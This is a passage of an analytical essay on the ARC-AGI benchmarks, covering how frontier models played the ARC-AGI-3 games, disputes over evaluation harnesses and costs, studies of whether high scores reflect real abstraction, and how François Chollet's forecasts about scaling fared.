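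The most common failure was identifying what an action did without working out what it was for. In the game cd82, the player turns a container and dips it in paint to copy a pattern shown in the top left corner. By its sixth move, Claude Opus 4.7 had identified that one key turned the container and another poured or dipped paint. It never connected these actions with copying the pattern, and scored zero. Eight of the eleven people who tried cd82 finished it.

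The models also mistook new games for Tetris, Frogger, Pong or Sokoban, then wasted actions testing rules from those games. GPT-5.5 mistook ls20 for Breakout, in which the player breaks bricks with a ball, and scored zero on ls20 too.

The third error was winning a level without understanding it. In ka59, a game with two characters and two target outlines, Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions. It wrongly believed that a click teleported the character it was controlling, but the level was easy enough that this did no harm. The second level required it to match shapes and push them. Opus kept clicking on the targets to fill them and got no further. Its score for the game was 2.04%. Since ka59 has seven levels, the first is worth 1/28 of the game, so the score implies a human baseline of about 28 actions. Opus was only moderately less efficient than people on that level, and nearly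 all of its lost points were for levels it never completed.

The two models failed in different ways. Opus 4.7 often settled quickly on a wrong theory and acted on it. GPT-5.5 often found the right idea but didn't stick with it. In the game ar25, where the moves are mirrored, it identified the mirroring but then went on to consider Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

These runs used the standard harness, or for GPT-5.5 a variant that had the model describe its thinking more fully. OpenAI later found that the standard harness deleted its models' private reasoning after every move. That loss may partly explain why GPT-5.5 kept starting over with new theories. It fits Opus 4.7 less well, since that model held on to a theory for too long.

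### What GPT-6 Astra did differently

In the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra kept its notes in a compact code that it made up as it played. ARC Prize published some of these notes. In the game s5i5, which has colored mechanisms that grow and shrink, one plan reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". It lists three changes to the mechanisms in the order Astra meant to make them, with 8 and 10 standing for colors. Another note records which cell to click for each operation. In a different game, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" means that on turn 5 the player is at (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west.

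Earlier models had also written notes, but the foundation judged Astra's unusually precise. They connect each control with its effect and each effect with a plan, which Opus 4.7 had failed to do in cd82. Short notes also leave more room in the model's memory for the game's history.

The foundation also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, an outside team's harness that lets a model run its own code. Astra wrote small programs for each game. In tu93, a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat, one for moving guards, and a fourth to check its predictions against what happened on the screen. This is close to the program synthesis that Chollet had expected to succeed on ARC, except that the model wrote the programs without being told to and gathered its own examples by playing.

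In a run with the provider adapter at maximum reasoning effort, Astra scored 98.6% and used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, with 51.7% fewer per level on average. The foundation found that leading models either failed to understand a game or played it about as efficiently as people. It had expected that AI might finish the games but would need many more actions to explore them. Programs that search by brute force still need many more actions.

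The comparison somewhat favors the model. The testers earned $5 for each game they finished and nothing extra for saving actions, so they had good reason to try things out instead of stopping to think. Astra's thinking did not count as actions. Still, a system that guessed blindly could not have finished in half as many actions as the humans. Whatever Astra knew beforehand, it learned the rules of these games in fewer actions than most successful human players needed.

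### The harness dispute

The foundation's original policy was to use no special harness for official scores, on the grounds that a person who knows the games can put much of the solution into the software. It had seen this in tests of a Duke University harness that lets a model run Python code to search the history of its moves. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a version of the game tr87 without this harness and 97.1% with it. On another game, bp35, it scored 0% with or without it. The foundation concluded that models could read the frames, and that a harness built around a few games might not help with others.

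momom2 compared this policy to forbidding written chains of reasoning on ARC-AGI-1, and predicted that the test would become "pretty trivial" once developers trained models to set up such tools for themselves. The foundation's paper partly agrees. It recalls that chain-of-thought reasoning began as an outside technique before OpenAI built it into o1, and expects the best general ideas from harnesses to end up in models in the same way.

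In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI objected that the standard setup was not neutral and identified two problems. First, the setup deleted the model's reasoning after each move, so GPT-5.6 could see its past actions and brief notes but not the thinking behind them, and had to work out the game again. Second, the harness dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so the record can hold about 40 frames at most, and some levels take more moves than that.

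OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning from move to move, and the other, called compaction, summarizes old material instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model used about a sixth as many output tokens.

The new score isn't directly comparable with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, although it was higher and The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported it as better. OpenAI had used the public games, while Opus 5's score came from the semi-private ones, where GPT-5.6 had scored only 7.8% in the standard harness. If the two settings had improved that score by the same proportion as on the public games, it would have reached about 22%. It is also unclear which set is harder. The foundation's paper describes the public games as easier, while ARC Prize's testing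 policy describes them as harder. GPT-5.6's standard scores fit the paper's account.

Chollet responded by ruling out any harness built to beat the test or containing knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings that were open to every customer and not developed for ARC-AGI-3. He acknowledged that different settings for different companies could make comparisons less equal, but thought this acceptable if testers clearly reported the settings and the cost.

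The provider adapter follows this rule. The foundation ran GPT-6 Astra both ways, at six levels of reasoning effort. Four of them show the pattern:

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
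| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The level of reasoning effort made almost no difference with the adapter but a large difference in the standard harness, where the model oddly did better with no reasoning than with a little. This may be because a model without private reasoning thinks in its visible reply, which the standard harness keeps. On the games that Astra won with both harnesses, the adapter runs used about half as many tokens and were more than three times as fast.

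The adapter seems the fairer way to compare a model with people, because people can remember what they were thinking a minute ago. It gives the model no information about the games and no tools that the testers lacked. The standard harness measures more narrowly how well a model can play when it has to decide at every turn what to write down. It is still useful for comparing companies on equal terms, and the model's notes can be inspected, unlike the reasoning the adapter stores.

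Software built for the games can raise scores much further than general settings do. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes a harness called Schema. With Schema, a model decides what the objects in a game are and writes the rules as a program. The model tests the program against everything it has seen so far and uses it to plan moves. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, Schema scored about 99% on the public games. GPT-5.6 scored 95.35% with Schema, compared with 13.3% in the standard harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's settings.

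Schema's scores are slightly inflated, because Zeng and colleagues replayed any game that scored below 80% with a stronger model or a higher effort setting and kept the better result. They could also study the public games while choosing their method. The result would not count as a measure of general intelligence under Chollet's rule. But GPT-5.6's weights did not change, so the model already had most of the abilities it needed to play these games. It lacked a reliable way to store its observations and test its hypotheses.

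### The cost of a run

GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games. The foundation says it paid its testers $115 a session, in which they attempted about nine games, or $12.78 per attempt, plus a $5 bonus for each win. If they won 42% of the time, as on the public games, each game a person completed cost about $35, roughly a tenth of what Astra's cost. On the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, GPT-5.2 had already been cheaper than the human testers.

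The games cost more because a model has to read a new frame after every action, and a game can take hundreds of actions. Better play lowers the cost, which is probably why Astra's cheapest run in each harness was the one with the most reasoning. All of its runs exceeded the $10,000-per-run limit in the foundation's testing policy. If a person's cost is measured by brain energy instead of fees, it is 0.067 cents per game, about 1/500,000 of Astra's.

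### The offline competition

Small systems had beaten the leading language models in an early trial of the games. In the summer of 2025 the foundation ran a 30-day contest with three public games and three hidden ones. Tufa Labs won with 12.58%, using a small neural network that learned which actions would change the screen. The second-place program mapped the frames it had seen and how to get from one to another. Both tried as many actions as they could to find a winning combination, which is the kind of play that the scoring formula penalizes.

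By June 2026 Tufa Labs had switched to a language model. Its entry, The Duck, won the first of the year's two mid-contest prizes. It used an open 27-billion-parameter Qwen model that played by writing and running Python code. According to ARC Prize, the team found that hand-made tools hurt the model's performance and that it did better when it could improvise. The runners-up used a model that took pictures of the board as input and chose the next few actions directly.

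Tufa Labs also won the final contest, with 72.56% on the private games, and Fields Model came second. Nobody claimed the $700,000 Grand Prize. Frieder reached 75.56% on the public leaderboard in a nine-hour run on a single graphics card, using the same large Qwen model he had used for the grid puzzles. His agents test their ideas about a game in short bursts of actions. They save confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts in files so that these are not lost when the model's memory fills up. The system does not train on the test games, so it keeps what it learns about them only in those files and the model's current context.

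These scores are close to the 70.3% that GPT-6.2 Astra achieved in the standard harness, although the contest systems used much less computation. However, the contest teams had the advantage of designing their software for ARC-AGI-3, and their systems played a different set of hidden games.

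## Whether high scores show abstraction

An ARC score counts correct answers, regardless of how the solver reached them. A solver that found the intended rule gets the same credit as one that relied on a coincidence in the examples, provided both produce the correct grid. A high score is therefore only indirect evidence of the ability Chollet set out to measure, and several groups have looked for more direct evidence.

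### Right answers from unintended rules

One way to check is to have the solver state its rule. Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute did this with ConceptARC, a set of simple ARC-style puzzles with 480 test grids. Each puzzle tests one of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside". In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), Beger, Yi and colleagues had three reasoning models from that year give both an answer grid and a rule in English. They judged by hand whether each rule was the intended one, an unintended one that still fitted the examples, or wrong. They did the same with rules that people had written in an earlier study.

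In one puzzle the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro instead sorted the shapes by size, broke ties using the arbitrary digits that stand for colors, and removed the first two. This rule fitted the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. In another puzzle the answer is the color in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 instead took the second smallest of the least common digits, which happened to give the right answer.

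| Solver | Correct grids | Share of correct grids with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 75.6% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 19% |
| People | 73% | 7% |

The researchers could not classify 19% of the people's rules. Excluding those raises the human figure to about 9%, still a third of o3's. If only correct grids with an intended rule count, o3's score falls from 75.6% to 55%. Assuming the unclassified rules were like the others, the human score falls from 73% to about 67%, which puts people ahead of o3.

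The comparison is not quite equal, because the people saw colored pictures and the models saw digits. People might also find patterns in the digits if they worked from them, but nobody has tested this. Beger and colleagues reply that others had used scores from this same text format to claim that models reason with humanlike abstractions. When the models worked from pictures, the score instead understated how often they found the intended rule. For example, o3 got only 29.2% of the grids right but stated the intended rule for 40%.

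The rule a model states may also differ from what it did internally, though the rule and the grid matched in over 90% of the cases the researchers examined. The study is good evidence that o3 and its contemporaries often got right answers for the wrong reasons. It is weaker evidence about the models of late 2026, since o3 scored only about 3% on ARC-AGI-2.

### Using a rule in other ways

Someone who understands a rule should be able to do more with it than fill in one grid. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested this on the 400 public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. The name refers to "Potemkin understanding", a term for answering test questions correctly while failing closely related ones that a person who understood would get right. For each puzzle, a model had to use the rule in five ways:

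- **Definition:** write a program that applies the rule, which the researchers ran on hundreds of further examples.
- **Classification:** judge whether each of five new pairs of grids follows the rule, with no mistakes.
- **Generation:** make up a new pair that follows it.
- **Editing:** repair a pair that breaks it.
- **Inversion:** work backward from an output to a possible input.

For the earlier puzzle with the rule "mirror, then shift right", inversion would mean shifting an output left and mirroring it back. The researchers also made 50 new puzzles, called P-ARC, which they judged to be harder than ARC-AGI-1 and easier than ARC-AGI-2.

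| Model | Public puzzles: answer grid | Public puzzles: all five uses | New puzzles: answer grid | New puzzles: all five uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 58.2% | 45% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 37.6% | 64% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 46.6% | 31% | 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9% | 20.6% | 24% | 1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 38.6% | 17% | 2% |

Part of the drop comes from requiring success at all five uses, since a solver with an independent 90% chance at each would manage all five only 59% of the time. But this requirement also reveals differences between models that the answer-grid score does not. Gemini and Claude score almost the same on answer grids but are 20 points apart on all five uses, while Kimi scores lower than MiniMax on answer grids but much higher on all five uses.

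Beger and colleagues also argue that models contradict rules they have stated correctly. On the public puzzles, when a model's program was right but its answer in another use of the rule was wrong, the two agreed only 21% of the time. This figure is of limited use, because a fully correct program cannot agree with a wrong answer. A more useful measure is how often models with correct programs made mistakes elsewhere. By the researchers' counts, such models failed to produce a valid new example 16% of the time on the public puzzles and 40% on the new ones.

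Each of these tasks began in a fresh conversation, so the model had to work out the rule again without seeing its program. Some failures may therefore reflect unreliability rather than a rule that the model can use in only one way. The group found further evidence of unreliability in another experiment, on 20 puzzles where GPT-5.4 had passed all five uses. Trying each use once more produced a failure in 25.5% of trials, and repeating a single use five times produced one in 20.2%. Testing different uses exposed more failures, but repetition alone would have exposed most of them.

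The study's largest gap is its lack of human scores. The researchers kept a new puzzle if at least one colleague, usually out of two or three, could solve it, and they did not test people on the five uses. The average online worker solved only 60% of the public training puzzles at the first attempt, so people might also do badly on all five. On the new puzzles, the models accepted between 47% and 71% of human-made wrong answers as correct, but people might accept many of them too. Ahn and colleagues note that human errors on ARC often come from plausible ideas about the rule.

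The models mostly ran at low reasoning effort, and Claude's score on all five uses fell from 37.6% to 21.8% without a thinking budget. All five models predate the rapid gains of summer 2026. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each scored 0.5% or less on ARC-AGI-3, so their results may be a poor guide to models that now score close to 100%.

### Ten test grids for one rule

ARC puzzles usually have a single test grid, so a solver can get one right by luck with a rule that is only partly correct. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, generated 1,600 new puzzles on the ConceptARC concepts and gave each one ten test grids. They tested only models whose weights anyone can download. The best, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%.

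The model may have known the rule in more than 23% of cases, since a solver that always has the right rule but makes a mistake on one grid in ten would complete all ten only 35% of the time. But random mistakes can't fully explain the result. If the model had the same independent 63.5% chance on every grid, it would complete about 1% of the puzzles. It evidently grasped some rules firmly and others only partly or unreliably. The study did not test people.

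Mondorf and colleagues also recorded the network's activity just after it had processed a puzzle's examples, to test whether puzzles that require the same operation, such as moving or recoloring an object, produce similar activity. In the middle layers, the activity for a puzzle was closer to that for one with the same operation than to that for one with a different operation 73.4% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The figure was still 71.6% when they compared only puzzles that looked alike. A comparison based on visual features alone reached about 60%.

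So the model had formed some abstractions that hold across different-looking puzzles. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* argues that ARC scores are evidence of understanding only when accompanied by evidence about the mechanism. This finding is evidence about the mechanism, but it is incomplete because the researchers have not shown that the model uses these abstractions to produce its answers. They suggest testing this by altering the model's activity directly to see whether its answers change.

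### Practice on the same kind of puzzle

By January 2026 the foundation believed that training on large amounts of similar material was raising scores on both versions of the grid puzzles, an effect Chollet had wanted to rule out. *ARC Prize 2025* calls this problem knowledge overfitting. A model that has memorized its training examples fails on new ones, so hidden test puzzles can detect ordinary overfitting. They do not detect knowledge overfitting, because the model has practiced on so many similar puzzles that it needs only a modest ability to adapt to solve the hidden ones.

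The evidence for such practice was Gemini 3's use of ARC's color code, described earlier. The foundation could not measure how much the practice had helped.

Mitchell's group made a rough attempt to measure it by replacing the ten digits with symbols such as "!" and "&" and leaving the puzzles otherwise unchanged. Averaged over two runs, GPT-5.2's score on the public evaluation puzzles fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1, and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2. Beger and colleagues conclude that the model had overfitted to the usual digits.

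That is plausible, though they call the experiment preliminary, and unfamiliar symbols could be harder to read for other reasons. Earlier work found that small changes in how a grid is written can affect scores a lot. GPT-5.2 also kept most of its ARC-AGI-1 score in a format it had probably never practiced, so familiar digits seem to have helped it without accounting for most of its performance. The experiment can't detect practice on the rules themselves, because the new symbols leave the rules unchanged.

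The main reply to the overfitting charge is that developers have not seen the private puzzles, so they cannot have stored the answers, and each puzzle has its own rule. Mass practice has also not produced high scores by itself, as NVARC's 24% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles showed.

This is a good answer to the objection that models recall the solutions, but a weaker one to the foundation's own complaint that the hidden puzzles resemble the public ones too closely. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that designers must deliberately make private tasks different from anything they publish. The foundation therefore released only 25 of its games, and the hidden ones work in mostly different ways.

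A company can still invent its own practice games, and results on the public games remain open to doubt. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) reports scores close to the maximum on the public games but presents them as evidence about that set only. Two of the models in the study, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, were released after the games and may have been trained on material about them.

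### From puzzles to games

ARC-AGI-3 provides some of the evidence that Chollet lacked in 2019 on whether skill at the puzzles carries over to other tasks. These are some of the 2026 scores that ARC Prize lists:

| Model | Month | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 | September | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September | 89.2% | 35.00% |
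| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| Grok 4.7 | September | 61.4% | 10.05% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | October | 78.1% | 5.81% |

GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 differ by three puzzles on ARC-AGI-2 but by 92 points on the games. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also did better than the average person on the puzzles but very badly on the games. Evidently, a model can be good at inferring a rule from given examples without being good at finding things out by acting.

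The percentages exaggerate the split between ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, because ARC-AGI-3's squared scoring pushes scores for inefficient play toward zero. The average human tester got about 60% on ARC-AGI-2 and 48% on ARC-AGI-3's public games. GPT-5.6 scored far above that average on ARC-AGI-2 but well below it on the public games, at 13.3%.

Much of this shortfall came from the software around the model. OpenAI's two memory settings alone brought GPT-5.6 to 38.3%, not far below the average tester. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) describes a harness in which the model writes a program that imitates the game and keeps a searchable memory of what it has learned. GPT-5.6 scored 85.1% with this harness. In the same project, GPT-5.5 scored 50.2% with the searchable memory and 38.4% when it kept its notes in plain text files. These models could work out most of the rules, but they needed help to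 keep track of their findings and test them over hundreds of moves.

The harness accounts for less of the difference between models. In the standard harness, GPT-6 still scored 62.7%, compared with 7.8% for GPT-5.6. ARC Prize lists only one score for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, so the effect of better memory on that model is unknown.

The size of the frames also caused difficulty. *DiG-bench* (2026) reports an experiment with five games that imitate the logic of public ARC-AGI-3 games but use short strings of text instead of 64-by-64 grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4% on the semi-private games, cleared every level of all five. The copies were not exact, because some of the original logic is spatial, and clearing a level is easier than clearing it efficiently. Still, the result suggests that Gemini's near-zero score was partly due to trouble with large grids, as were the low ARC-AGI-1 scores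 of 2023 and 2024.

A model's ARC-AGI-2 score predicted its rank on the games well, but not how many points it would get. ARC Prize's list for July to November 2026 has 19 entries with scores on both tests, and their rank correlation is about 0.89, where 1 would mean the same order on both. Every model that scored above 30% on the games scored at least 83.9% on the puzzles, and no model below 83.9% on the puzzles got much more than 10% on the games. Skill at the puzzles therefore looks necessary for the games but not sufficient. However, this is only a pattern in the scores, and some of the high scores came from the more favorable provider adapter.

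The split has closed among the leading models. GPT-6.2, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 all score above 93% on ARC-AGI-2 and above 97% on ARC-AGI-3. The split remains in cheaper and open models.

*Continual-ARC* (2026) examines a different kind of transfer, from one ARC task to the next. In its tests, the model Kimi K3.1 Pro worked through a series of tasks and could keep material from earlier ones. Keeping this material saved effort on tasks the model had seen before, but not on new ones. People may not differ much from the model, at least on the grid puzzles, since Ahn and colleagues found that people's accuracy did not improve over 75 puzzles. The designers gave each puzzle its own rule, so solving one should not help much with the next.

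### Correlations with other abilities

Evidence from outside ARC is thinner. *Watson & Holmes* (2026) describes a test based on a detective board game. The solver reads clues one location at a time and answers questions about the case in its own words. The publisher does not put the cases online, so models are unlikely to have trained on them. The researchers compared the scores of models that had taken this test, both ARC grid tests and two other common benchmarks:

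| Correlation with | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions) | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Detective game | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Chatbot Arena (users' preferences between answers) | 0.51 | 0.47 |

ARC scores correlate with reasoning about written evidence, but ARC-AGI-2 scores track the detective game less closely than they track an exam that rewards expert knowledge. One might expect the reverse if ARC measured reasoning separately from knowledge. The result fits the foundation's view that current models' reasoning depends on what they know about a field. However, the models were mostly from 2025, and the comparison covers only those with scores on all five tests, so the difference between 0.64 and 0.84 could be chance.

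Almost any two AI tests would show correlations like these. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* gives a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyzed ten benchmarks and 156 models and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation in scores. Newer and larger models tend to be better at everything, so a high correlation with ARC need not mean that the other task draws on abstraction. A stronger test would compare models that are equally good overall to see whether those with higher ARC scores learn an unfamiliar task from fewer examples.

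ARC does differ from other benchmarks when people are included in the comparison. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* places models and groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, on one scale of ability. Its one-dimensional version leaves out tests that people find easy, such as ARC-AGI. An average adult knows far less than a language model and would rank low on most of the other tests, but could still beat most models on ARC until 2025. Until then, at least, ARC measured an ability that other benchmarks mostly did not.

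## How both sides restated their claims about scaling

Chollet's 2019 paper combined a definition of intelligence, a test, and a view about which methods could pass it. He wrote that no existing machine-learning technique, including deep learning, appeared able to approach ARC, because each task had only a few examples and the evaluation tasks were unlike the training tasks. Since then he has kept the definition, replaced the test twice, and revised his view of the methods several times. Supporters of scaling have also changed their position, mainly by broadening what they count as scale.

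### From 2019 to December 2024

The first contest tested Chollet's view of the methods within a year. Brute-force search, an old technique, won it, while deep learning made almost no progress. His claim therefore held for machine learning, though search made some progress. Chollet and colleagues recall that in 2019 he described ARC as a program synthesis problem, which a system might solve by using a deep learning model to guide the search for programs. He set out the idea in detail in a talk in November 2020. So he expected neural networks to help with ARC, but not to solve it alone.

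By 2024 Chollet had added a claim about the whole field. In their report on that year's contest, he and his colleagues call the low scores "clear evidence of the conceptual limitations hindering AGI progress" and conclude that progress toward AGI had stalled between 2020 and early 2024. The 2019 paper does not support this conclusion very well, because the conclusion assumes that ARC is a good measure of general intelligence, and Chollet had no data on that in 2019.

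In his June 2024 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Chollet also said that OpenAI had set back progress toward AGI by five to ten years, because it had led the big laboratories to stop publishing their research and had drawn attention away from everything except language models. Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, returned to this remark in October 2026, when OpenAI held the top score on ARC-AGI-3. In Afifi-Sabet's view, better models don't show that their underlying architecture will lead to human-like intelligence.

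Nobody can check how fast AI would have progressed without OpenAI, but later events count somewhat against the charge. Chollet and colleagues wrote that ARC was still unbeaten as of 5 December 2024. Fifteen days later, OpenAI announced o3, the first system to pass the contest's 85% target. Chollet could reply that OpenAI had to go beyond pretraining alone to pass it.

### What changed after o3

On the day of the announcement, Chollet wrote that o3 could adapt to tasks it had not encountered before, something he had said static language models could barely do. He added that it was not AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles. He wrote that AGI will have arrived when it becomes "simply impossible" to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI, a new criterion that ARC Prize quoted a year later.

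This criterion is much easier to apply than the 2019 formula, since anyone can try to invent such a task. But it leaves out priors and experience, which are central to the formula. Suppose a company prepared a system for so many kinds of task that nobody could find a gap. The system would meet the criterion but score low on the formula, because it would have little left to generalize to. The criterion also depends on the ingenuity of the people who design the tests.

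In 2025 Chollet narrowed his criticism of scaling to the pretraining of ever larger models. The Decoder reported on a talk in which he compared skill to traveling on an existing road network and intelligence to building new roads. He argued that making models bigger no longer advanced intelligence, and he credited the recent gains to test-time adaptation. He proposed combining deep learning, for quick pattern recognition, with symbolic reasoning, for problems that need exact steps. Later that year, in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) wrote, "Large-scale pretraining has plateaued on true generalization."

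In 2019 Chollet doubted that any existing deep learning technique could approach ARC. After 2024 he could no longer say this of deep learning in general, because o3 was a deep learning system, so he limited the claim to pretraining. The narrower claim is easier to defend. In the talk, he supported it by pointing out that GPT-4.5 and Llama 4, two large models of early 2025, scored 0% on ARC-AGI-2. Those models could hardly reason at length, but o3 could, and it scored only 1% to 2% on the same test, according to The Decoder. The scores are therefore weak evidence about which approach was better.

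### Reasoning tied to knowledge

ARC Prize made its largest concession at the end of 2025, when it wrote that reasoning models had shown "non-zero fluid intelligence" and compared the invention of long chains of reasoning to that of the transformer. In January 2026, *ARC Prize 2025* said these models could reliably automate a kind of task, without new science, if pretraining had covered the relevant knowledge and there was a way to check the answers. Its examples were the gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and a perfect score at that year's ICPC, a programming contest.

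The report kept the 2019 emphasis on efficiency and added a new explanation of what was missing. It argued that the models' reasoning depends on their knowledge of a subject, while human reasoning "is not similarly bound to knowledge". It therefore called for new ideas, such as a way to separate reasoning from knowledge. It said that machines that adapt efficiently enough to produce paradigm-shifting innovation remained "firmly within the realm of science fiction."

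The contrast with people seems overstated. A chess master finds good moves largely by drawing on positions she has studied, and she may be no better than anyone else at diagnosing a broken engine. People can solve simple puzzles in unfamiliar settings with little relevant knowledge, and ARC relies on this, so the difference may be one of degree.

The claim is also hard to test without an independent measure of what a model knows, because one can attribute any success to training that covered the subject and any failure to training that did not. ARC-AGI-3 was a reasonable attempt to get around this, because its designers made games that differed from one another and from anything they had published. GPT-6 Astra came close to completing them all, so either its general knowledge covered more than the designers had expected or its reasoning was less tied to knowledge than the foundation had thought.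 The foundation's second condition did hold, since a player can see the result of every move.

### The September 2026 revision

Before releasing ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize expected people to remain more efficient than machines. GPT-6 Astra's results proved this wrong, and in September ARC Prize called the model a step change in what leading models can do.

The result matters more than another high score would have, because efficiency is the most distinctive part of Chollet's definition of intelligence and action counts are the closest any version of ARC has come to measuring it. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Until September it criticized AI mostly for its inefficiency, but its reasons for not calling Astra AGI concern the range of skills tested. It points out that the games have a narrow format, fixed goals and rules that never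 involve chance, so they don't represent the complexity of the real world. TNW reported that Mike Knoop, ARC Prize's co-founder, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

Based on the 2019 paper, the foundation could also have objected that Astra started the games with far larger priors than any person. That objection would have been harder to answer, but nobody can measure a language model's priors.

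Chollet changed his timetable as well. In February he had given ARC-AGI-3 about a year and said that scores would rise fast if the big laboratories targeted the test as they had targeted ARC-AGI-2. After Astra's launch he wrote that progress had come "about 2x faster than I anticipated" and that its speed would surprise many people. Users quoted both posts in September in a forum thread started by intenex. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), which retells a report by The Decoder, reports that he also brought forward his forecast for AGI but gives no new date.

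In the September post he treated the result as a sign of faster progress, although under his February condition he could have dismissed it as the product of companies preparing for the test.

### How the forecasts turned out

Chollet and the foundation have made enough specific forecasts to compare with events:

| Forecast | Made | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A language model is unlikely to reach 80% on ARC-AGI-1 within a year | June 2024 | o3-preview passed 80% in six months, with heavy computation |
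| Every leading system will adopt program synthesis or closely related search within 12 to 24 months | December 2024 | Right if long chains of reasoning count as search |
| Test-time training, or something derived from it, will become popular from 2026 | December 2024 | Widely used in contests, but ARC Prize mentions no weight updates in GPT-6 Astra's runs |
| o3 could score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2 | December 2024 | Right: the released o3 scored about 3% |
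| ARC-AGI-3 will last about a year | February 2026 | It lasted about six months |
| AI will need more actions than people on ARC-AGI-3 | Before March 2026 | GPT-6 Astra needed fewer |

Each time Chollet forecast that a limit would last, it was overcome sooner than he expected. His clearest success, the forecast about o3 and ARC-AGI-2, concerned a model that already existed and puzzles he had helped to design. He seems better at finding the weaknesses of present systems than at judging how long those weaknesses will last. That is a reason to take his tests seriously and to be cautious about his timetables, including the shortened one.

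The forecast about program synthesis is the hardest to judge, because Chollet and his colleagues use the term broadly. *ARC Prize 2025* suggests that a chain of reasoning can be read as a program written in ordinary language. The 2024 report had already described test-time training as related to program search. In that account, program search combines a few general operations deeply, while test-time training combines many specialized operations, stored in a network, shallowly.

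This is a useful way to compare the methods, but it makes the forecast hard to prove wrong. If a program can be any series of steps that solves a problem, almost any successful method counts as program synthesis. The forecast fits Greenblatt's system and the leading contest entries of 2026 even if program synthesis means only searching for code and running it. It fits Astra in the foundation's standard harness less well in that narrower sense, because the model there planned its moves in notes and could not run code.

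### Whether the goalposts moved

Some critics say that Chollet moved the goalposts by releasing a new test whenever AI passed the last one. His definition of intelligence doesn't justify this complaint, because it averages over a whole scope of tasks, so no single test could show that a system has general intelligence. Chollet also acknowledged in the 2019 paper that ARC fell short of the paper's own requirements.

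The critics have a better case about how Chollet and the foundation presented the test. The abstract of the 2019 paper says ARC can measure "a human-like form of general fluid intelligence". ARC Prize's launch announcement of June 2024 called a solution "on the critical path towards AGI". A reader could fairly have concluded that a machine with a very high score would be close to AGI. By the launch of ARC-AGI-3, the foundation was saying in advance that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

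Applying the December 2024 criterion means making a series of new tests, each an attempt to find something that people still do better than AI, so it matters how long each test lasts. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years before a model passed 85%. ARC-AGI-2 lasted at most 15 months and ARC-AGI-3 less than six, counting the score Astra achieved with OpenAI's memory features. Three cases are too few to establish a trend, and the effort companies put into each test also varied. But if models pass the next tests as quickly, AGI will be getting close by Chollet's own criterion.

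Some people think AGI has already arrived. Intenex argued that a model must be "effectively AGI" if it nearly completes the best-known test of progress toward AGI, even after several harder versions of that test. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was less definite. When reporters asked whether Astra could mark the arrival of AGI, he answered, "I think it might be about this model," according to TechSpot's *OpenAI welcomes the "AGI era" with GPT-6 Astra*.

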